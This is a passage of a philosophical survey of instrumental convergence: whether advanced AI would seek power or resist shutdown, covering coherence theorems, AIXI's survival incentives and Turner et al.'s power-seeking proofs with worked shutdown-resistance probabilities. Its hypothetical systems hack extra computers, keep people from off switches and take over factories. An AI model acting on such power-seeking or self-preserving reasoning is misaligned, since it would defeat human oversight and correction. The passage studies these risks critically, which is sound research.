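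Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In the shorter version, the third premise compares aligned systems with misaligned ones, and power-seeking first appears in the fourth. This makes it clearer that the role of convergence is to take the argument from a system with the wrong goals to one that seeks power. Thorstad takes the case for the third premise to be that useful goals which power wouldn't serve are hard to find, so in this version the premise may need only Goal Realisation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates misalignment from power-seeking in much the same way. It also lists an easily missed precondition, that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods.

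Carlsmith's premises are in one respect easier to satisfy than Thorstad's strongest claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith says only that *some* systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. He also says that the power-seeking will scale in aggregate, so many systems that each took a moderate amount of power could together disempower us. A single very bad system might also be enough. But the convergence thesis was meant to give us a reason to expect such a system, and if we give up the claim about a wide range of agents, we need another reason.

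By misaligned behaviour, Carlsmith means unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose a system in charge of an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted town B to have some too. This could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. It would be more worrying if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith hypothesises that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective, we should by default also expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some of the inputs it could receive.

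His basic reason is that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition", and that a system which plans with an accurate model of the world can notice this. He suggests thinking of power as options. The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them leads to something it prefers.

The phrase "almost by definition" is open to Gallow's reply about birthday candles, but Carlsmith also treats convergence as an empirical claim. He says that money, computing power, energy, skilled labour and social influence in fact help with a very wide variety of objectives.

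He also allows for exceptions. The grid system might never consider power-seeking plans, perhaps because training had discouraged them. It would then have to plan well in general while consistently overlooking one kind of plan that would serve its objective, which feels to him like "a delicate dance". Or its objective might be faulty but still rank power-seeking plans very low.

Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't devote their lives to seeking power by saying that getting it usually takes more effort than it's worth to them. It makes little sense for most of us to try to start a billion-dollar company, but most of us would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Gallow agrees about the company. Carlsmith suspects that an advanced AI system will often be in a position like that of the person crossing the street, whereas Gallow thinks we can't tell by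 reasoning alone. Carlsmith himself considers this step one of the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

### More resources rather than what?

Everyone so far has described power as helping with, or promoting, a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that no existing account of what it is to promote a goal will support the dangerous conclusion. He sets out Bostrom's reasoning in two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to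 act to acquire extreme levels of resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise and disputes the second.

Most philosophers who write about promotion say that an act promotes a goal when it makes the goal more probable. This definition needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin tests three using the example of Artie, an academic who wants a job and then tenure.

One answer, "more probable than if Artie did nothing", fails if the department will hire Artie unless it hears from him again. Doing nothing is then his only way to get the job, but it can't make him more likely to get it than doing nothing does.

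Another answer is "more probable than if he didn't do this particular thing". Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would get him the job, and he'll write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

The third answer is "more probable than it was just before". Suppose there is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, a 10% chance that he'll publish now and then, and a 2% chance that he'll publish nothing. His chance of tenure is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes now and then, and 0.1% if he publishes nothing, so his overall chance is about 91%. If he decides to publish now and then, it drops to 75%. Under this answer, the decision would count as working against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

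Sharadin solves this by making every such claim a comparison. Occasional publishing promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The premise about resources is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the agent would do instead.

If the alternative is to acquire no resources at all, the premise is true of almost any goal, but it should worry us only if the agent has to choose between everything and nothing. Sharadin compares this to a man called Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no cause for alarm, because Brett can eat something else. If the alternative is a moderate amount of resources, the premise would be worrying, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now will do as well with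 a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class will do better without the million.

On a rival account, an act promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal more closely. Each grain of sand that Sia counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. Owning more doesn't, unless the goal is about owning things. This account supports Sharadin's argument too easily, because it also implies that buying a ticket to Paris doesn't promote the goal of being in Paris. Someone at home with a ticket is no more in Paris than someone at home without one. Sharadin notes that the account's defenders usually combine it with a claim about probability, which brings back the need for comparisons.

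Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to be better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that even for these goals, having more resources is different from trying to get more. Acquiring extreme levels of resources is harder than acquiring moderate ones, and some of the ways the attempt can fail are worse.

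Defenders of convergence can avoid part of this dispute by stating the dangerous claim without the word "promotion". An expected-utility maximiser compares all its options and picks the best, so they can claim that, for most goals, pursuing extreme power has a higher expected utility than anything else the agent could do. The alternatives include pursuing moderate power, so to answer Sharadin's objection they must still show that the extreme option has the higher expected utility once we count what it takes to get there.

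### What extra options are worth

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's goal, so we treat the value of each outcome to the agent as an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each option leads to a different outcome, and the agent picks the best. With *k* options, the best is worth k/(k+1) on average. (The *k* values divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the best value lies one gap below the top.)

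| Options | Average value of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 0.900 |
| 99 | 0.990 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

More options are always better on average, so Goal Realisation is true in this model. Now suppose that the agent can try to increase its options from *k* to *m*, but gets nothing if the attempt fails. If its prospects are worth these averages, it will try whenever the risk of failure, *r*, satisfies

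(1 − r) × m/(m+1) > k/(k+1), or r < (m − k) / (m(k+1))

To go from 2 options to 9, the agent would accept a risk of up to 7/27, or 26%. To go from 99 to 999, it would accept only 0.9%, although it stands to gain 900 options instead of 7. Starting from 99 options, it would never accept a risk of more than 1%, however many it could gain. If success were certain but required giving up some value, the agent would give up as much as 0.233 for the smaller increase and only 0.009 for the larger one.

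So, like Svarc's father, an agent can find more power useful however much it already has, and still lose almost all interest in taking risks for it. But an agent with very few options has good reason to gamble. If it had only one option, it would accept a 44% risk to get nine. This fits what Cappelen and colleagues say about AI systems that people treat badly.

The result depends on the assumption that no outcome can be worth more than 1. An agent with 99 options can already expect 0.99, so it has little to gain from more. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so high values are rare but have no upper limit. The best of *k* options is then worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k on average, which is 5.18 for 99 options and 7.48 for 999, and the agent would accept a risk of up to 31% to go from 99 options to 999. An unlimited paperclip maximiser that could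 turn ten times the resources into ten times the paperclips would accept a risk of up to 90% to get those resources. The acceptable risk can be almost anything, depending on how steeply value rises with power.

The averages also reflect our uncertainty about what the agent wants, but the agent itself knows. If it already has an option worth 0.95, it won't accept a risk above 5% for anything, and if its best option is worth 0.1, it will accept a much higher risk. The figures are limits on the risk it would accept, not estimates of the risk it would face. A system that was almost certain to succeed would go ahead even with a limit of 0.9%.

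### A checklist for proofs

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that many published theorems prove something close to the claim that matters, but not the claim itself.

1. Start from an agent that pursues a goal, and give some reason to think that AI systems will be agents of this kind.
2. State how probable each possible goal is. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences in a one-off decision, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. "Most goals" therefore has no clear meaning until someone supplies a probability distribution.
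3. Define power so that its usefulness isn't true by definition, and show that when the agent has more of it, people have less.
4. Compare seeking great power with everything else the agent could do, including seeking a moderate amount.
5. Count the costs and risks of getting power as well as the benefits of having it, and state whether the value of outcomes has a ceiling.
6. Put a number on "likely". A better than 1/*n* chance can be far below an even one.
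7. Derive how much power the agent would seek, and show that this is enough to disempower humanity permanently.
8. Take account of the designers, who choose what to reward and test what they get, and don't draw goals out of a hat.

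## From general intelligence to an agent with a goal

Every argument so far assumes an agent that already has a goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence doesn't determine which goal an agent has, but it might still guarantee that the agent has one.

Suppose engineers build a system that can prove theorems, plan an election campaign and diagnose an illness as well as any human expert. It knows a lot about which means lead to which ends, but having that knowledge doesn't imply having a goal, since a library contains a lot of it too and doesn't pursue anything. Most derivations of instrumental convergence start from an expected-utility maximiser, so they need a separate argument that a generally intelligent system would be one, or close to one. People have based such arguments on the penalties for inconsistent choices, the definition of intelligence, and what customers will pay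 for.

### The cost of going round in circles

Yudkowsky illustrates the penalties with a pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to replace the pineapple with onions, and then the onions with mushrooms, both for free. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

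If the diner will pay a penny for each improvement, every lap costs three cents.

| Step | The diner gives up | The diner gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushroom slice and 1¢ | Pineapple slice | 1¢ |
| 2 | Pineapple slice and 1¢ | Onion slice | 2¢ |
| 3 | Onion slice and 1¢ | Mushroom slice | 3¢ |

After a hundred laps, the diner has paid three dollars and has the same slice as at the start. Philosophers call this a money pump. They call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the original slice and the money dominates trading in circles. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would prevent this loss, and the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another.

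An agent can also waste things without having a circle in its preferences. Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with $100 million and doesn't care about money for its own sake. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more people by moving the money. To avoid this kind of waste he has to act as if he had put a consistent price on a life, such as $500,000, even if he would be horrified to hear it. (There are complications when an option costs more than he has left.)

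None of this involves risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with in the 1940s. They considered an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
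- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem lets us turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose an agent prefers two cups of coffee to one, and one to none. We can give two cups a utility of 1 and no coffee a utility of 0, then find the gamble between them that the agent likes exactly as much as one cup for certain. If that gamble has a 70% chance of two cups, one cup has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict choices we have never seen, such as that the agent will prefer an even chance of two cups (0.5) to a 60% chance of one cup (0.6 × 0.7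 = 0.42).

Omohundro argued in 2007 that agents that don't maximise expected utility have "vulnerabilities" that make them lose resources for nothing. Yudkowsky and others concluded from arguments of this kind that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not it contains anything like a utility function, because designers, training and competition will all tend to remove wasteful behaviour. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he says we probably won't be able to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much cleverer than we are, so it will look consistent to us.

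### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for this conclusion and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with the four axioms, but not with dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects maximising expected utility with avoiding dominated policies. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

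Thornley's main doubt is about completeness. Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. Many people still wouldn't prefer either, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. We can't represent them as maximising expected utility, because equal utilities for the egg and the album would imply that they prefer the egg plus a dollar, and unequal utilities would imply that they preferred one of the original options.

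There is a money pump for gaps too, but an agent can avoid it without giving up its gaps. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for both. You don't prefer what you have, so you might accept. Then they offer you the egg alone for the album, and you might accept that as well, which leaves you with the egg but without the dollar. But your preferences don't force you to make either trade, so you can follow the rule of never choosing anything you like less than something you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades.

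A commenter on Thornley's post answered with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that an agent without cycles may still not be an expected-utility maximiser. The commenter thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, but agreed that no theorem meets it and that anyone who argues for risk from AI must explain separately why an AI would have goals at all.

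Gaps in an agent's preferences could matter a great deal for instrumental convergence. If the coffee robot has a gap between delivering the coffee and having its owner switch it off, it doesn't prefer spending effort to keep the owner away from the switch over being switched off. But the gaps would have to be in the right places, because a machine with no preference between eggs and albums may still seek as much electricity as it can get.

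### How much consistency is worth

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) questions other steps in the argument. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument shows that certain agents will pay a fixed price to avoid a risk however small it is, which may be strange but isn't a guaranteed loss. For example, an AI that thought the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk of it or a 0.01% risk.

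He also doubts that advanced systems would bother to make themselves immune to money pumps. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences, like the diner's, even when each member's preferences are consistent. This happens on a board of three if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Yet companies in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote. Presumably this does them little harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

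A money pump harms an agent only if someone operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. People who want to take advantage of others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Achieving consistency also takes computing power that could go to something more useful. Bales concludes that we should expect optimisation to push AI systems part of the way towards expected-utility maximisation, perhaps most strongly in situations they meet often.

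### A utility function for every twitch

We could know that a system maximises expected utility and still know nothing about what it would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. With that utility function, the robot has no use for money or more computers. The diner could also be maximising utility, if they want an evening in which the slices go round in a circle.

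We can block the trick by limiting what the agent may care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a small model world in which only the state at a final time has value. Suppose an agent can reach either the kitchen or the garden from both the hall and the stairs. It chooses the kitchen from the hall and the garden from the stairs. If only the final location matters, no strict preference between the two places fits both choices. Consistency now constrains the agent's behaviour, but only because we have assumed that the agent cares about where it ends up and not how it gets there.

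*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but adds that a system will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser helps us predict its behaviour. Modelling the twitching robot this way doesn't help, because its utility function is just a list of its twitches. But knowing only that a chess program is trying to win lets us predict a good deal about thousands of games.

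Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a fuller reply. She argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and that looking consistent from outside is different from being consistent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

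Grace applies this to an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it was getting for $5. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it cares about money and gym access and weighs them differently each time, then it or its makers have a reason to correct it. The corrected program will probably want much the same things and pursue them with less waste. It is very unlikely to want some exact series of purchases for its own sake.

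Grace doesn't claim that this shows advanced AI will be goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent. Her answer to Shah is persuasive for systems that already have something like preferences, and it fits with Bales's view that optimisation pushes systems only part of the way in a certain direction. But this pressure can only make existing preferences more consistent, since the diner could be pumped for money only because they already cared about both pizza and pennies.

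### Intelligence as a score

Another way to get a maximiser is to define intelligence so that the most intelligent agent is one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. Its score is

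Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter limit to at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The score is a weighted average in which simple environments count most. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first environment adds 0.1125 to its score, and earning 0.2 in the second adds about 0.0002.

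AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so nobody can build AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

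On this definition, perfect general intelligence involves maximisation, but only because Legg and Hutter built it into the definition. The goals also come from outside the agent, as rewards. A paperclip maximiser that ignored its rewards would score poorly in almost every environment, however cunning it was. Legg and Hutter's score measures how well an agent pursues the goals we set it, so a system could do very well on every task we gave it and still have no goals between tasks.

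### Would the ideal agent want to survive?

In Hutter's original design, AIXI exchanges signals with its environment but isn't part of it, so nothing that happens there can damage its program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau instead let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, and gave the agent a "delusion box" to alter its own inputs. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward at every step. After that, only damage to its code could reduce its total reward, so it would behave exactly like an agent whose sole task was to survive.

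This result depends on how the designers set the rewards, so it doesn't prove that intelligence alone leads to self-preservation. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter examined this dependence in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In AIXI's calculations, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, for instance, the agent's estimate is 2%. A dead agent collects no further reward, so the calculation treats death as a reward of zero for ever.

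Whether zero is good or bad depends on the rewards the agent could get by staying alive. Suppose an agent expects ten more steps, with an average reward of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can shift the scale down by subtracting the same amount from every reward.

| Range of rewards | Average reward | Total if it goes on | Total if it ends now | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | Avoids death |
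| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Seeks death |
| −1 to 0 | −0.6 | −6 | 0 | Seeks death |

If the agent couldn't die, the subtraction would make no difference, because every policy would lose the same amount. An agent that can die escapes the deductions by dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that a shift of this kind can turn an agent that clings to life into one that ends it as soon as it can. (They also prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will go on surviving.)

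Designers could easily, by accident, give an agent a reason to switch itself off. Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 points for delivering the coffee but loses a point for every second it takes, to encourage speed. A six-second trip earns it 4 points, so it has a reason to stay on. But a fifteen-second trip leaves it with −5, so it would do better to press its own off switch in the hall.

So self-preservation doesn't follow from intelligence alone, since the same ideal reasoner can strongly favour either survival or death. This result is limited, though, because AIXI counts only the rewards it receives while it exists. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world also counts paperclips that others will make after it is gone. Adding a constant to the utility of every possible world changes none of its choices, so survival is useful to it if more paperclips would exist with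 it than without it, wherever its designers set the zero point of utility.

### Agents for sale

People may build agents even if intelligence doesn't require it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks it is far from obvious that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent. But he expects people to choose to make AI systems more agentic, because a system that carries out complicated plans by itself can replace human labour and may eventually do many jobs better than people. Carlsmith's argument relies on similar incentives. These incentives give us a reason to expect agents without relying on money pumps, and Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence arguments.

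He gives the example of language agents. A language model isn't much of an agent by itself, but people can build it into a larger system that is. Someone states an objective in words, the model writes a plan, software carries out the steps, and the results go back to the model, which revises the plan. Suppose a shopkeeper asks such a system to raise online sales by 10% within a month. Its plan might include getting access to the shop's accounts, asking for an advertising budget and buying better software. These are small examples of the resources and tools on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. The system can pursue them as steps in a plan, whether or not it has anything we would call a desire.

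This is the most convincing of the three explanations, but it supports something weaker than a maximiser. The shopkeeper wants sales to rise by 10% and assumes the system won't cheat the customers. An employee who tried to raise sales without limit would soon lose the job. Buyers of AI systems will pay for an assistant that doesn't give up at the first error message, but they will also pay for one that stops when told. Tarsney cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Much depends on whether the system pursues what the shopkeeper meant, and training partly determines that.

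Tarsney still assumes expected-utility maximisation in his theorems, and he calls this a substantive assumption. It constrains how an agent chooses its means, but is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

### Good enough, and more than one goal

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the paperclip machine has three plans and will accept any whose expected output reaches its target.

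| Plan | Expected paperclips | Target 900 | Target 1,500 | Target 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the one press | 1,000 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Try for a second press | 1,600 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Take over the factory next door | 5,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A maximiser would take over the factory. A satisficer with a target of 900 could choose any of the three plans. If it considers the simplest plan first, it runs the press and harms nobody, but if it picks an acceptable plan at random, it takes over the factory one time in three. Satisficing removes the reason to prefer the takeover but gives no reason to avoid it. The satisficer might even build a maximiser to do the work, since that plan could easily reach the target. With a target of 4,000, it takes over the factory, just as the maximiser would.

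A satisficer needn't be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly. This person may be coherent, since they could plan to go by sea. The clearest cases of incoherence involve refusing a means that one believes is necessary. Extreme power would help with many goals, but it is necessary for far fewer.

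An agent with several goals can still be a maximiser. Suppose a factory system cares about output, honesty and staff safety, and rates a takeover +10 for output, −1 for honesty and −1 for safety. If it adds these scores with equal weights, the total is +8 and it goes ahead. It is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility function has three terms. If it instead acted only when a majority of its goals favoured the action, it would reject the takeover by two to one. It would also reject the takeover if a negative score on any one goal were enough to rule an action out.

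So the number of goals matters less than how the system combines them. Voting can produce cycles, as on Bales's board, while vetoes can produce gaps like Thornley's, where neither of two options ranks above the other because the concerns conflict. Like Grace's second couple, such a system has a reason to settle its internal conflicts. If it does so by adopting fixed weights, it becomes a maximiser. Companies have long managed without fixed weights, so we shouldn't assume that every system would become one.

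An agent with a modest goal still has some reason to stay switched on. If someone turns off the satisficer before it has run the press, it will miss even a target of 900.

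## Deriving self-preservation

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on because it was told to fetch coffee. The instrumental convergence thesis is about most goals, so one example does little to support it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best-known result that covers "most" goals at once, without assuming that the agent wants to live. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, while one that keeps running can usually choose among several futures, and the proof compares these options.

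### A map with three exits

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite number of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Turner and colleagues first leave the rewards out, which lets them study how an optimal agent would behave in the same environment under many different reward functions.

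Their example is a map with eight states. The agent starts in a hall. From there it can go into a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never return to the hall. Each room has a doorway, with a top spot and a bottom spot beyond it. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay only at the bottom spot, because it has to leave the top one on the next step. In the shutdown state, every action keeps it there.

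A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted the same way as later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays forever at the bottom of the left room makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits there. If it alternates between bottom and top, it makes about 5.26 visits to the bottom and 4.74 to the top. We get the value of a policy by multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results. If the reward is 0.4 at the bottom and 0.6 at the top, staying put has a value of 4 and alternating has a value of about 4.95.

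The visit distributions available from a state formalise what we would normally call the agent's options. The shutdown state has only one visit distribution, whatever the agent does. We can leave some options out of the proofs, such as alternating between the two spots in the right room, because staying at the better spot is always at least as good.

### Putting a number on power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they define it as an average:

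POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn from state *s* under the reward function R. We subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how probable we think each one is.

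If every state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the map gives these values.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Left room, bottom | Stay, or alternate with the top | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.588 |
| Right room, bottom | Settle at either spot | 2/3 | 0.667 |

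The 1/2 and 2/3 are the averages k/(k+1) for one and two options, from the earlier calculation of what extra options are worth. The left room's value falls between them because the agent can collect the reward at the top only every other step.

### Moving the rewards around

All these values depend on what we assume about rewards. If we were certain that only the shutdown state gave any reward, it would have the highest POWER on the map. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a single such assumption, so they looked at what happens when the same rewards move to different states.

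If a reward function gives one point for the bottom of the left room and nothing for anything else, the agent should go left. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, spot for spot, the agent should go right. Every reward function that favours the left room has a mirror image that favours the right one, but the reverse isn't true. For example, if the top spot in each room pays one point, the agent should go right, because it can collect the point every step there but only every other step in the left room. Swapping the rooms' rewards leaves this function unchanged, so its mirror image also favours the right room. The reward functions that favour the right room therefore include all the mirror images of those that favour the left, plus some others.

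This is the sense in which going right is better for "most" reward functions. Start with any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and list every version that results from assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. Turner and colleagues call this list an orbit. Their claim is that on every such list, at least as many versions favour going right as favour going left. They count each version once, and acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice. (Whether the count tells us anything about trained agents is a separate question.)

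Their option-keeping result generalises the example. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many versions on every list, at any discount rate. A similar result shows that the first action also tends to lead to more POWER. Each result requires the parts of the map to connect in a certain way, and the example meets both conditions. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase, for instance, will tend not to break it, because it can't undo the break. However, the copy has to be exact, and small irregularities in the probabilities can prevent that.

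An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often, so the result isn't true by definition. In one of Turner and colleagues' maps, the agent can go north or north-east. Going north gives it a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, because north lets it settle in three states instead of two. But the two states it can reach by going north-east are among those three, and going north is a longer route to them. One of these two is the best of the three with probability 2/3, so north-east is optimal twice as often as north.

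### Why shutdown usually loses

The shutdown result is about agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, so only the state where they settle matters. If an agent can settle in several different states, then under most reward functions it won't settle in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one of these states, and since the agent can never leave it, it can avoid settling there only by never entering. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room can also leave, so it may well pass through even though it probably won't idle there for ever.

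Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their example, going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of places or patterns of movement the player could settle into. They keep the rules of the game but vary the rewards, and show that optimal players tend not to go left, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the real score. However, the "game over" screen shows the player's final position, so a death elsewhere in the maze counts as a different lasting state. The result therefore shows only that optimal players tend to avoid dying immediately, and some may still aim to die elsewhere in the maze.

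We can put a number on the tendency if we return to independent rewards that all follow the same distribution. Reordering such rewards changes nothing, so the list has only one entry and "most" becomes a statement about probability. Suppose that shutdown is one lasting state and that staying on leads to *k* others, all equally easy to reach. Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

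1 / (k + 1)

That is 25% for k = 3 and 10% for k = 9. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter as long as ties have probability zero. In the calculation for acceptable risks, by contrast, the answer could be almost anything, depending on the distribution.

It leaves out what resisting shutdown would cost, though. Suppose the agent has to keep people away from the switch for ever, which takes *c* off its reward at every step. It then resists only if the best of the *k* states beats shutdown by more than *c*. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

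(1 − c) − (1 − cᵏ⁺¹) / (k + 1)

| Ways of staying on | Shutdown is best | Resists at no cost | Resists at a cost of 0.2 | Resists at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 55% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 79% | 49% |

If resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, the agent is never more likely than not to resist, however many options it has. More options can only bring the reward of the best alternative closer to 1, which leaves at most 0.5 after the reduction, and half the time the reward for shutdown is higher than that.

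Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. Their results are about optimal policies on finite maps that the agent can see in full, but in most real tasks the agent can't see everything, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also point out that designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they offer only a conjecture about agents that gather resources at other people's expense.

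One of their own examples shows how a limited agent can differ from an ideal one. The agent can go left, where two lasting states are easy to find, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An ideal agent has more power on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one state there, so its power is 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left.

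### Ninety ways to count sheep

Thorstad objects that designers could reverse the shutdown result by changing the states available to the agent. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other, and each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep.

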